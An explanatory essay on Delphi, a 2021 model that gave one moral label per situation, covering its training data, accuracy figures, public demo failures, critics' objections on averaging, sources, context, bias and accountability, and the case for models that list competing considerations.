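# From single-verdict moral classifiers like Delphi to models that generate considerations

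## Delphi: how a model gave one moral label per situation

Machine ethics is the study of whether computer systems can make or predict moral judgments and how to build systems that do. Since about 2020, much of the research has used language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. A researcher types a short description of an action, and the model returns a moral assessment of it.

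Given the description "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", one kind of model returns a label, such as "it's okay" or "it's wrong". Another returns a list of considerations (values, rights and duties that bear on the situation) and marks whether each supports or opposes the action. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this lie as an example. It lists honesty as a value that opposes the lie and the friend's well-being as a value that supports it, treats economic well-being as irrelevant, and gives no overall verdict.

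The best-known labelling model is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in October 2021. They described it in a preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and in a journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Delphi is a single-verdict classifier, which gives each situation one moral label without listing considerations for or against. Critics objected to it on several grounds, and some of its developers later built the model that produces such lists. Judging whether the new format answers the critics requires knowing in some detail what a Delphi label was and how it was produced.

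### Labels, descriptions and plural values

Delphi learned by supervised training, in which engineers collect many inputs, each paired with the answer a person gave to it (the label), and adjust the model's internal parameters until its outputs resemble those labels. They hold back some of the pairs to test the model afterwards. A high score on this test means that the model reproduces the kind of labels it learned from. If the people who wrote the labels shared a mistake, repeating that mistake raises the model's score.

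This matters because moral sentences can make two kinds of claim. "Most people in this sample think it rude to mow the lawn late at night" is a descriptive claim, and a survey could show it to be false. "It is rude to mow the lawn late at night" is a normative claim. It judges the mowing itself, and a survey can't settle it because most people might be wrong. The Delphi team presented the model as descriptive. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* they write that they are not trying to develop a prescriptive morality, which would tell people or machines how to act, and that the dataset represents its annotators' judgments without endorsing them. Some philosophers think descriptions of common judgments can support conclusions about what people ought to do, but the team left that argument for later.

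Delphi was meant to describe how annotators would judge a situation, but it returns "it's wrong" rather than "the annotators would probably call this wrong". A user who has not read the paper therefore sees only a normative statement. The next section covers critics' views on how much the descriptive intention matters given this wording.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. Monism is the opposite view, that every value reduces to a single one. A monist who thinks that only happiness matters would judge the lie in the earlier example by estimating whether it produces more happiness than the truth. A pluralist would say that honesty and the friend's feelings both matter in their own right, and that something of value is lost either way.

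People often confuse value pluralism with relativism, the view that no moral system is more correct than another. But a value pluralist can believe that cruelty is bad everywhere, and even that there is a right answer about whether a particular lie is wrong. Political pluralism is a separate view about the benefits of diversity in a democracy and about sharing power among groups. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish the three and don't take a hard stance on any of them, though their modelling borrows from value pluralism.

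A single label is compatible with value pluralism. Someone who feels the pull of both values still has to choose whether to lie, and "it's okay" may be a fair report of their decision. But nobody can tell from the label alone which values were involved, or whether the case was easy or close.

### Why examples and not rules

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from the bottom up. Most work on AI ethics had been top-down, starting from principles such as "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "keep your promises", as the Hippocratic Oath and the EU's AI Act do. Jiang and colleagues gave two reasons for their choice.

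The Delphi team's first reason is that abstract rules conflict in real cases, and machines are poor at resolving the conflicts. Their example, close to the one above, is "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", which falls under both "it is wrong to lie" and "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones". Neither rule includes a way to settle the conflict. They compare this with early artificial intelligence, whose builders tried to write the rules of intelligent behaviour in logical form and got systems that broke on ordinary input. Modern systems did much better by learning implicit patterns from examples. The team therefore took the conflict of values, which a list of considerations would show, as a reason to skip the rules and learn directly from what people conclude.

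The team's other reason is that researchers who write down moral rules have to choose them, and so build in their own moral views. Using a large collection of other people's judgments on simple, familiar cases leaves less room for this. The team rightly claims only to reduce the researchers' influence, because choosing the collection is also a moral choice. For example, they included one dataset specifically to counter racist and sexist outputs, which is a top-down aim pursued through examples.

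Both reasons draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a "decision procedure for ethics". A philosopher would ask many people to judge many moral cases and look for patterns the judgments share, so that individual quirks and biases are filtered out. The philosopher would then state these patterns as general principles, which Rawls called "explications", and apply them to new cases. Rawls never carried out the procedure, which was hardly feasible at the time. Some fifty years later, cognitive scientists ran small laboratory versions. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as the same procedure at scale, using crowdsourcing to gather the judgments and a neural network to find the patterns.

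*Can Machines Learn Morality?* argues that one attraction of the method is that it works whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, refining common judgments may lead towards them, much as science grew out of ordinary perception. If morality is a human construction, the method still gives a picture of the moral views many people share. The second claim looks safer than the first, because reaching moral truth would require refining and filtering the crowd's judgments, and the team used them unchanged.

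The comparison with Rawls is also weak at the last step. Rawls's philosopher ends up with principles that other people can read and dispute, whereas Delphi's patterns are spread over 11 billion numerical parameters and a user gets only one answer per case. Jiang and colleagues concede that the model is opaque, and partly for that reason they later built a hybrid version with explicit rules.

Rawls came to think that the 1951 procedure was incomplete, because people can share a prejudice and looking for common patterns in their judgments then preserves it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that ethical theory has to "work from both ends", with general principles correcting common judgments and common judgments correcting the principles. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and it is now standard. The Delphi paper acknowledges that Delphi supplies only the common judgments,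 without general principles to correct them.

### How four datasets became 1.7 million pairs

The team built the training set for the first version of Delphi entirely from existing datasets, all produced by crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). They called it the Commonsense Norm Bank, or Norm Bank for short. Nearly all of it comes from four datasets.

Social Chemistry is by far the largest. Its everyday situations come from two Reddit forums (one where people confess things and one where they ask whether they behaved badly), the advice column *Dear Abby* and a collection of very short stories. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 of these situations. Each rule pairs a judgment with an action, such as "it's rude" with "running the blender at 5am".

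ETHICS is a benchmark of scenarios with a right-or-wrong label. The Delphi team used only the short scenarios on common-sense morality, which are one or two sentences long. ETHICS excludes divisive questions such as mercy killing and capital punishment by design, so people could be expected to agree on these cases.

Moral Stories is a set of seven-sentence narratives that each give a norm, a setting, a person's intention, one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it, and the consequences of both. Social Bias Frames contains online posts with notes on whether they are offensive and whom they target. The team turned the posts into actions by putting a verb in front. For example, one post became "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women" and had a negative label.

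| Source | Label the source provides | Free-form pairs in Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Three classes, plus the crowdworker's own words | 971,620 |
| Moral Stories | Good or bad action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Offensive or lewd, or neither | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Right or wrong | 20,948 |

The team used templates to turn rules and actions into training pairs, each with an input and an answer. For the rule that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason, one pair had the action alone as its input and "it's okay" as its answer. Another pair phrased the action as a question ("Can I change plans if there's a good reason?"), and two more added the situation in which the rule first arose. Each Moral Stories action appeared in six forms: the action alone, the action with its setting, the action with its setting and intention, and each of these again as a question.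 The team also varied the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza", "eat pizza") so that the model could handle differences in wording.

A further 477,514 pairs came from treating Social Chemistry's rules as statements to accept or reject. A program added a second version of each rule with the judgment flipped, so "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" was paired with "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". The correct answer to the first is "yes, it is kind" and to the second "no, it is kind". A fifth dataset, which plays little part in the papers, adds 28,296 comparisons between two situations, bringing the total to 1,670,620.

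The usual description of Norm Bank as 1.7 million human judgments therefore needs qualifying. Social Chemistry accounts for about 87% of the pairs, and if every rule went through every template, around 240,000 rules were enough to produce them. The same arithmetic for the other sources suggests that roughly 300,000 separate judgments underlie the whole collection. That is still a large number, but the wording varies much more than the moral opinions do, and most of the opinions come from one project's crowdworkers, who commented largely on Reddit posts and an American advice column. Jiang and colleagues describe the annotators overall as primarily educated, white and based in the United States.

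The labels also differ in how detailed they are. In Social Chemistry, a crowdworker chose words such as "it's rude" or "it's understandable". For ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, the Delphi team matched each plain good or bad label to a phrase from a prepared list, and for Moral Stories they derived the phrase from the class. Delphi's vocabulary can therefore make its answers look more finely judged than some of the underlying data was.

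### What goes in and what comes out

Delphi has two main modes. In yes/no mode, the input is a statement that already contains a moral judgment, such as "women cannot be scientists". The output is a class, agree or disagree, and a short text, in this case "no, women can". The team defined the task as predicting whether "general society" agrees with the statement, but the annotators just described are a narrower group than that term suggests.

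In free-form mode, the input describes an action or asks about one. The lie to a friend would go through this mode. The output again has two parts, a class and a text label of a few words. The class is positive, negative or discretionary. Discretionary means the matter is up to the person, as with "eating apples", which is neither wrong nor especially praiseworthy. For "driving your friend to the airport without bringing your license", Delphi returns the label "it is irresponsible", and for the question whether you can drive your friend there in the morning, it returns "it is considerate".

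The discretionary label covers actions that carry no particular moral demand, so it doesn't fit hard cases like the lie to a friend, which involves two moral demands at once. No class means "there are weighty reasons on both sides", so the model still has to label such a situation positive, negative or discretionary.

Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters that treats every task as turning one piece of text into another. The team started from UNICORN, a version of T5-11B that colleagues had already trained further on six sets of common-sense questions about physical objects, social situations and what is likely to happen next. They reasoned that moral judgment needs facts about the world. For example, knowing that one shouldn't ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires some grasp of what electricity does. The extra training made little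 difference, since a Delphi trained from plain T5-11B scored within 0.3 percentage points of the real one on every automatic measure. Training Delphi took about 72 hours.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues offer Norm Bank through a request form on the project's code page, *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, and ask anyone who wants the trained model to write to Jiang.

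### What the accuracy figure counts

In the main result, Delphi's predictions match crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on Norm Bank items it had not seen. The preprint reports several scores, and "accuracy" means something different in each. The figures in parentheses are what a program would score by always giving the most common answer.

| What counts as correct | Free-form mode | Yes/no mode |
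|---|---|---|
| The class is the same as the crowdworkers' class | 80.4% (40.6%) | 98.0% (50.0%) |
| The same, with positive and discretionary merged into one class | 93.5% (66.1%) | only two classes |
| The text label leans the same way, by automatic comparison | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| New crowdworkers find the text label plausible | 91.2% | 94.3% |

The 92.8% matches the average of the two numbers in the bottom row to one decimal place, so it appears to be a plausibility rating. The team drew 1,000 examples from each mode, showed each of Delphi's text labels to three crowdworkers and took the majority view. They did not record who the crowdworkers were.

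A plausible answer need not be correct or match what the original annotator wrote. The difference hardly matters for most everyday actions, since nobody finds "it's good" a plausible response to helping a friend spread fake news. It matters a good deal for the lie, where an evaluator could reasonably accept "it's wrong" but might also have accepted "it's okay" had the model returned that. This kind of test measures whether a model's answer falls within the range of acceptable ones, but not whether the model can detect that the range is wide.

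The strict three-way score is 80.4%. It rises to 93.5% when the positive and discretionary classes are merged, so that confusing them no longer counts as an error. The argument for merging them is that the border between them is vague, which is fair, since it matters little whether eating apples is good or merely fine. Still, the lower figure is more informative for anyone who cares about the difference between "you did well" and "that was up to you."

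Delphi's 98% accuracy in yes/no mode is less impressive than it looks, because the items are ordinary rules of thumb and versions with the judgment automatically reversed. The task is largely to tell "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" from the same sentence with "rude" in place of "kind".

Delphi scored 86.9% when trained on 0.1% of the examples, about 1,400 items, and 93.2% when trained on the full Norm Bank. It would be too strong to conclude that the crowd's judgments hardly matter, but a good part of the ability seems to have been present in the pretrained model and to have needed only a modest number of examples to come out in the right format.

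The crowd's judgments did matter, since the rest of the data produced a steady gain.

### When the context changes

The more interesting claim for Delphi is that its label changes sensibly when the description changes, since a table of labels would be enough to pass a test on "stealing". Delphi returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child". Similarly, it returns "it's okay" for "throwing a ball", "it's dangerous" for "throwing a metal ball", and "it's rude" for "throwing a meat ball".

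To measure this, the team wrote 259 situations by hand, starting from simple actions and adding or changing context. Delphi labeled 88.7% of them correctly. When an added phrase shifted people's judgment, Delphi's label always shifted in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases by the same amount. Training on varied contexts helped. A smaller model trained on a mixed 1% of Norm Bank scored 89.7% on the held-out items, compared with 87.1% for one trained on a set seven times larger that contained only bare actions.

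These are good results for 2021, though 259 is a small number and the people who built the model also wrote the test. In explaining their hybrid system, Jiang and colleagues describe "killing a bear to save your child" as a conflict between "do not kill" and "save life", and note that people who rank those rules differently could reach different views. Delphi's label for the case, "it's okay", changed in the right direction but doesn't show this conflict.

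### The comparisons with GPT-3 and GPT-4

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with the general-purpose language models of the day, and these comparisons are now dated. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, scored 60.2% on Norm Bank with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with 30. The later GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. On the 259 hand-made situations, GPT-3 scored 72.6% with 30 examples and 75.4% with three. The team reported that Delphi led GPT-3 by 16.1 points on these situations, measured against the lower, 30-example score.

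They concluded that general training does not give a model the full ability to predict human moral judgment, and that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. The results support a narrower conclusion, because Delphi was trained on 1.4 million pairs in the same format and from the same sources as the test, while GPT-4's prompt included none. Part of the gap must come from Delphi's familiarity with Norm Bank's labeling conventions, such as where annotators draw the line between good and discretionary. GPT-3's 60.2% also seems to rest on a different measure from Delphi's 92.8%. It equals the average of two automatic class scores, 52.3% and 68.1%, and no crowdworker rated those answers for plausibility.

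GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old, so its 79.5% is no guide to current models. Testing methods have changed less. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations mainly check whether a model matches human judgments on carefully curated scenarios. They doubt that this is enough for systems that give moral advice or act on their own. The same doubt would apply to a newer model with a higher Norm Bank score, which would show that the model predicts Norm Bank's annotators better.

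### What a single label was good for

One label per situation has practical advantages when another program uses the label. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose among candidate sentences while a second model wrote short stories. Human raters scored these stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for care, fairness and similar qualities than stories from the strongest baselines, with no loss in the quality of the language. With 100 further training examples from each of two collections of hate speech, Delphi also beat the best alternative model at detecting it, by 4.05% on one and 5.81% on the other. Other researchers used Delphi to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. A filter of this kind needs a quick answer it can act on, and another step would still have to turn a list of competing values into a decision.

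Advising people is a different use, and the team did not claim Delphi was fit for it. Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions, and they leave theorists and society at large to debate whether any successor should be. When they wrote this, people had already been typing their own questions into an online demo of the model for years.

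## The objections to Delphi, stated as things to check

The Allen Institute for AI released a public version of the model, Ask Delphi, with the preprint on 14 October 2021. Anyone could type in a situation and get back a label, with a link for sharing it on Twitter. Within a few weeks the site had received three million different queries, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, and many users wanted to see the model fail.

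The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) lists several bad verdicts that were easy to get from Delphi. Delphi returned "wrong" for drunk driving but "okay" for having a few beers while driving "because it hurts no-one". Adding "if it makes everyone happy" to a description made the label positive for almost anything, including genocide. In a mode that compared two statements, Delphi rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay.

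Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, two philosophers writing for the Carnegie Council, record that the institute added a disclaimer within days, and later three boxes that users had to tick before asking anything. The developers also filtered some outputs, and the comparison mode disappeared. Dawson (2021) found in *An ‘ethical’ AI trained on human morals has turned racist* that by early November, the question about committing genocide to make everybody happy returned "It's wrong". Yejin Choi, a senior researcher on the project, told GeekWire that the fear of a new moral authority was "an irrational response", since people judge one another's conduct all the time without becoming authorities.

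Embarrassing outputs are fairly weak evidence against a whole kind of model, because developers can patch them. Talat, Blix and colleagues made the more serious criticism in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a response posted on 7 November 2021, and in their revised conference paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). The revision uses Delphi as a case study but criticizes the task of predicting moral judgments from text, so its argument would hold even if every output in The Verge's list had been sensible.

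### Short texts in place of situations

Talat and colleagues' context objection is that Delphi's input, a sentence about a situation such as "stealing money if you are bored", usually leaves out who is acting, towards whom and when. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read them as text than when they acted them out in virtual reality. They add that it may be impossible to determine in advance which facts a moral decision needs, so someone typing a description can't be sure it includes the facts that matter.

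The Delphi team can answer part of the objection by pointing to the model's sensitivity to added detail, such as the label that changes when killing the bear saves a child. But Delphi can't indicate which missing facts would change its answer. When the GeekWire reporter asked whether it is okay to lie about something important to protect someone's feelings, Delphi returned "It's okay". Most people would first want to know what the lie was about and whether the person would rather have heard the truth.

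A short text can also leave out what kind of question the user is asking. "Should I do my homework?" might be about the user's wishes, goals or obligations, and Talat and colleagues count only questions about obligations as ethical. They found that Delphi returned the same sort of label for all kinds of "should". It called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is health advice. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee "if you're Mormon", which reflects a religious rule, and called cleaning a toilet with a national flag "indefensible", which is largely a political view.

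Jiang and colleagues reply that they included social conventions on purpose, because recent moral psychology finds no coherent boundary between conventions and morals. This is a reasonable defence of the training data, but it works less well for the output. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) tested the demo on 16 short stories about strange but harmless behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over his Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people had seen little wrong with such behaviour, rating it 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 as wrong and none as discretionary.

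### Describing and prescribing

The prescription objection, made by Talat and colleagues, is that a model that outputs moral verdicts creates and reinforces norms, whatever its developers intended. They argue that a moral judgment ranks actions or states of the world as better or worse, so making one is a claim about how things ought to be. If Norm Bank were a perfect sample of moral opinion, it would be useful for describing what a population thinks. Sociologists and psychologists already do this with surveys and experiments, and the new method would have to be validated against theirs. Delphi instead takes a new case and returns a verdict on it.

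The critics also found places where the Delphi team went beyond describing people's moral judgments. The original preprint presented Norm Bank as a "moral textbook" for machines, which implies that it teaches what is right rather than reporting what people think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* notes that the preprint's tables marked some outputs in bold because three of its authors considered them approximately correct. One was that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant, although the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommends moderate consumption. Marking that output as correct endorses the advice itself, and crowdworkers' views can't establish whether the advice is right.

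*Can Machines Learn Morality?* compares Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions from thousands of people since 1981 and reported the dominant ones by country or region. Nobody thinks the survey's staff endorse the opinions they report, and the paper says Delphi's outputs can be read the same way. It adds that concluding people should follow the dominant opinion requires a further argument, which it does not offer.

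The comparison fairly describes what the team meant. It is less convincing as a description of what users saw, because a survey table identifies its respondents and shows how they divided, while Delphi's label does neither. The demo later moved closer to the survey format. By January 2022, each answer came with a note that Delphi had extrapolated it from a survey of US crowd workers and that it might be offensive, as Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022) reports, but the label itself still read "It's wrong".

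The team's other reply is that they never intended Delphi to advise anyone, and both the demo and the papers state this clearly. Allen and Karlan doubt in their Carnegie Council article that disclaimers are enough. People who set out to trick the model find its flaws in minutes, but someone with a sincere question may never see them and may trust a "moral oracle" more than they should. The Delphi team accept that misuse could turn such systems into moral authorities, and they support regulation to prevent it. The two sides disagree about how ordinary users behave, which neither had measured in 2022.

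Allen and Karlan also objected that the first preprint dismissed ethical theory as "arbitrary and simplistic" and ignored two decades of work on combining rules with learned judgments. The later journal article instead takes its framework from Rawls, cites some of that work, and has a philosopher, Regina Rini, among its authors.

### The ox and the average

Talat and colleagues make the averaging objection with their best-known comparison, a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess came very close because there was a true weight, and guesses that were too high tended to cancel guesses that were too low. The critics say that moral questions have no comparable answer to check against, so treating them like the ox is a category error. A model that turns pooled judgments into verdicts treats the common view as the correct one. Their example is discrimination against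 Roma people, which majorities in some parts of Europe support. A model trained on judgments collected there could return "it's okay", and the critics hold that this verdict would be wrong. Past generations accepted slavery in much the same way, and later ones will probably find some of today's common opinions just as hard to believe.

The mathematics of training makes it clearer where the disagreement disappears. The critics assume that training minimises the usual quantity

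−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

where sₙ is the description of a situation, jₙ is the judgment an annotator gave, and p is the probability the model assigns to that judgment. The sum gets smaller as the model puts more probability on the answers that people actually gave. Suppose that 60 out of 100 annotators would call the lie to a friend wrong and 40 would call it okay. The sum is then smallest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 and "okay" a probability of 0.4. At best, the critics say, the model reproduces the result of polling one population at one time.

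So a well-fitted model would contain an estimate of the split in judgments, but the user doesn't see it because the program prints only one answer. This is closer to majority rule than to averaging. Part of the objection is therefore about the output format, which developers can change without collecting new judgments.

Delphi's early demo returned "It's murder" for "aborting a baby", and version 1.0.4 returned "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues compare these answers with a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most cases. The update may have moved the label closer to majority opinion, but neither label shows that Americans are divided.

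Reporting the split would still leave the question, raised by Fraser and colleagues, of what a machine should do when 70% of annotators approve of an action and 30% do not. They mention the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars, in which most participants preferred the car to run over overweight people rather than athletes. Few people would want to build that preference into a car.

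In one of its two answers to the objection about averaging people's judgments, the Delphi team suggests that someone who believes in objective moral truth could see the crowd as people guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where many guesses combined come closer than one. The reasoning is the same as in the ox example, and it fails where people share a prejudice, because their errors no longer cancel out. This problem led Rawls to revise his procedure.

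The Delphi team's other answer is better. Critics argued that varied judgments are welcome in a description but useless as a basis for verdicts, because no one can follow all of them when they conflict. The team replies that moral philosophers normally begin with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, so initial conflict is no obstacle in principle. That seems right, but the team also concedes that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way those philosophers require.

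### Whose judgments

One objection is that Delphi's moral judgments come from a narrow group, which matters because a model that reproduces a poll depends on who took part. The first preprint claimed "diverse moral acceptability judgments" from people of any age, gender or background. *A Word on Machine Ethics* replies that the team gave no evidence of this and that the few available records suggest otherwise. It adds that Reddit, the source of many of the situations, has users who are younger and more often male than the general population. Even a demographically mixed group might not hold varied moral views, and nobody had asked the crowdworkers about theirs.

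Fraser and colleagues tested whether the narrowness showed up in the output by adapting questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook for the demo. One has 44 statements about what makes an action right or wrong, grouped under autonomy (personal rights and freedoms), community (duty and hierarchy) and divinity (purity and religion). People answer on a seven-point scale, which Delphi can't do, so the researchers rewrote each statement as ten prompts. They scored each statement out of ten, giving one point for each output that agreed with it and half a point for each neutral one. They treated two other questionnaires similarly. One covers five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), and the other measures agreement with utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good.

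Delphi scored highest on autonomy, then divinity, then community. Among the five foundations, it scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty. On the utilitarian scale, it agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good. This profile resembles survey results for young, liberal, highly educated people in the West, and the researchers conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the people who labelled its data.

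The match is only suggestive. None of the datasets recorded the annotators' politics, so the liberal label rests on general studies of Amazon's crowdworkers. The pattern is also weaker for stories than for abstract statements. Five of the stories describe acts meant to disgust people without harming anyone, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. People whose ethics rests on autonomy are unlikely to call these acts wrong, yet Delphi called all five wrong. It also returned "It's ok" for pulling a switch that kills one worker to save five, although it had rejected every general statement in favour of such sacrifices and rejected the sacrifice of one person for the rest in eight other stories.

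Jiang and colleagues mostly accept the objection about where Delphi's data comes from, and they call for data from around the world. Delphi picked up some knowledge of other cultures. It returned "normal" for greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in France and "rude" for the same greeting in Vietnam. But it also returned "normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where people consider it unclean.

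The team also reply that moral agreement is wider than critics suppose. They cite research in comparative law, anthropology and psychology that finds similarities between moral systems, and studies in which philosophical intuitions vary little between demographic groups, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute the finding about intuitions. This reply holds for the many simple cases in Norm Bank, since a different crowd would probably also say that helping a friend is good, but not for the cases on which groups differ.

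Collecting judgments more widely might not improve the outputs. Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist writing in Nautilus, points out that a sample representing all of humanity might be less liberal than Delphi's crowdworkers and produce more disturbing answers. Critics who raise the source objection want more people's views included, but the example of the Roma shows that they would not want a model to repeat some widely held views. A model that gives one verdict per case cannot easily satisfy both demands.

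### Bias and wording

The reliability objection, which is closest to what the public noticed, is that Delphi's outputs are biased, inconsistent or easy to change by rewording. A report archived in the AI Incident Database describes a user who entered "a white man walking towards you at night" and got "It's okay". The reporter called the answer for a black man "clearly racist".

Jiang and colleagues tried to measure such bias. They combined each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, such as "women" or "homeless people", to make 8,094 prompts like "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all 38 rights and counted each prompt the model's output contradicted as a sign of bias.

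Delphi failed on 1.3% of the prompts, or about 105. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports failure rates of 6.07% for identities related to wealth and class, 2.96% for continents of origin, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the team added "should" to the prompts ("poor people *should* have the right to own property"), the overall rate fell to 0.2%. They take this as a sign that the model distinguishes the world as it is from the world as people would like it to be. If so, some of the original failures came from ambiguous wording, since "homeless people have the right to" something can also describe how things are. Delphi still failed on some of the reworded prompts, including ones about homeless people and people from North Korea.

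The team then tried to correct the bias with more data. They paid annotators to correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 selected queries from the public demo, many of them about gender, race and other identities. At least three people worked on each query, which yielded about 200,000 new pairs. The retrained model, Delphi+, failed on 0.7% of the rights prompts and scored as well as before on Norm Bank. The failure rate for wealth and class dropped from 6.07% to 2.02%. The rate for religion rose from 0.22% to 0.44%, which could be one failed prompt becoming two.

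Halving the failures is an improvement, but the test covers a small part of what people complained about. It recorded no failures for sexual orientation, although the demo had rated being straight as more acceptable than being gay. Few annotators would deny a group a formal right, and stereotypes are more likely to appear in everyday questions about who is frightening or which places are nice. After several updates to the demo, Dawson typed in the names of countries and got "good" for the UK and the US, and "dangerous" for Nigeria, Mexico and Iraq.

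Delphi's judgments are also inconsistent, as its own team documented at length. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports that Delphi called practising the drums "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. It called torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but "okay" if others don't see it. Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it follows social tradition and the claim that such an action may be wrong, although one of the two must be true. People contradict themselves too, but Fraser and colleagues quote the philosopher Abby Jaques on why a machine deserves less patience: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy."

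The team tested a stronger correction for these errors, a system called Delphi-Hybrid. It splits a description into parts, generates paraphrases with GPT-3 and collects Delphi's label for each piece. It then adds labels from ten general rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. A solver discards labels that contradict one another, and a majority vote among the rest gives the verdict. The hybrid labeled "mass genocide for greater good" negative, while Delphi alone had labeled it neutral. Jiang and colleagues report that the hybrid scored 3.7% higher than Delphi on difficult queries from the demo and 2.0% lower on Norm Bank.

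Rules and selected data can therefore correct bias to a modest degree, but using them weakens the reply that Delphi only describes people's moral views. Once developers choose data to counter the crowd's views, or overrule the crowd with Gert's rules, the outputs partly reflect the developers' view of how things ought to be. The team acknowledge this when they call their aims primarily descriptive, with allowances for countering social bias. Olson, in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, thinks the allowance is unavoidable, because a purely descriptive model gives ethical outputs only if its inputs happen to be ethical. He may well be right, but then the developers must defend their own moral choices.

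### Debate and responsibility

The contestation objection, from Talat and colleagues, concerns the effect of verdicts on moral argument rather than their content. Societies change their moral views through dissent, as they did on slavery and gay rights, and people can dissent only if they can see a norm and argue against it. A model's verdict comes without reasons that people could dispute. It also appeals to a majority without letting anyone take part, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

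The public response to the Delphi demo counts somewhat against the strongest version of this objection. Delphi's labels set off a large argument, and people disputed them because they were blunt and easy to quote. But those people were treating the model as a curiosity. The objection has more force where a label decides an outcome, for example inside software that refuses a request, because the person affected may never see the label.

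The Delphi team has only partly answered these objections. They released the code, model and data for researchers to examine. Choi suggested to GeekWire that developers could explain an output by showing similar examples from Norm Bank. Delphi-Hybrid goes further by letting users see which rule or sub-judgment led to a result and change rules they reject. Jiang and colleagues note that the network of judgments could serve as the output when nobody needs a single verdict. That network is close to a list of considerations, which suggests that the team also saw the weakness of giving only a label.

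Talat and colleagues tie debate to agency, the capacity to act and to mean what one says. They argue that language models lack it, and that phrases such as "Delphi demonstrates strong moral reasoning capabilities" obscure this. Nobody, they remark, would say that engineers "empowered this elevator with the ability to ascend". Researchers still dispute whether language models understand anything, but the accountability objection does not depend on the answer. Crowdworkers can answer for the judgments they made, but the trained model makes new judgments on cases they never saw, in the name of a common sense that no single person holds. The developers can say that they only described other people's opinions, which leaves nobody to answer for the verdict. European data-protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, but that right is hard to use when the moral prediction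 is several layers deep in a system.

The Delphi team writes that humans, not algorithms, should decide whether and how to apply such a model, and that it supports regulation. Both positions are sensible, but neither establishes who would be accountable for a harmful label.

The critics conclude that any such model is "unsafe at any accuracy", a phrase that echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car design. They would rather developers build in protections that work without any understanding of ethics, as car makers do with seat belts. The slogan holds for most of the objections, because accuracy here means agreement with annotators. A perfect score would not fix the choice of annotators, the hidden disagreement or the missing responsibility. The slogan fits the reliability objection badly, since fewer contradictions and less bias would answer it. Safety also depends on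 use. A label carries little risk when it helps a program choose between sentences for a short story, but much more when it is offered as advice to someone in trouble.

### Seven objections to check

Replacing the label with a list of considerations would bear on these objections to very different degrees.

| Objection | What it claims | What a list of considerations could alter | Evidence that would show it |
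|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A model fitted to pooled judgments passes off the common view as the right one and hides disagreement. | It could show what speaks on each side of a divided case. | Where people split, the list contains the reasons each side gives, including the minority's. |
| Source | The moral judgments come from a narrow group of people. | Nothing by itself, since the considerations also have to come from somewhere. | People of different countries, religions and politics find their own considerations on the list. |
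| Context | A short text leaves out facts on which the judgment depends. | It could flag considerations that depend on unstated facts, though it can't supply the facts. | The list changes sensibly when someone adds a relevant fact, and marks what remains open. |
| Reliability | Outputs are biased, inconsistent or easily changed by wording. | One error would matter less among several items, but there are more items to get wrong. | Paraphrases produce the same considerations pointing the same way, and so do descriptions that differ only in the group they mention. |
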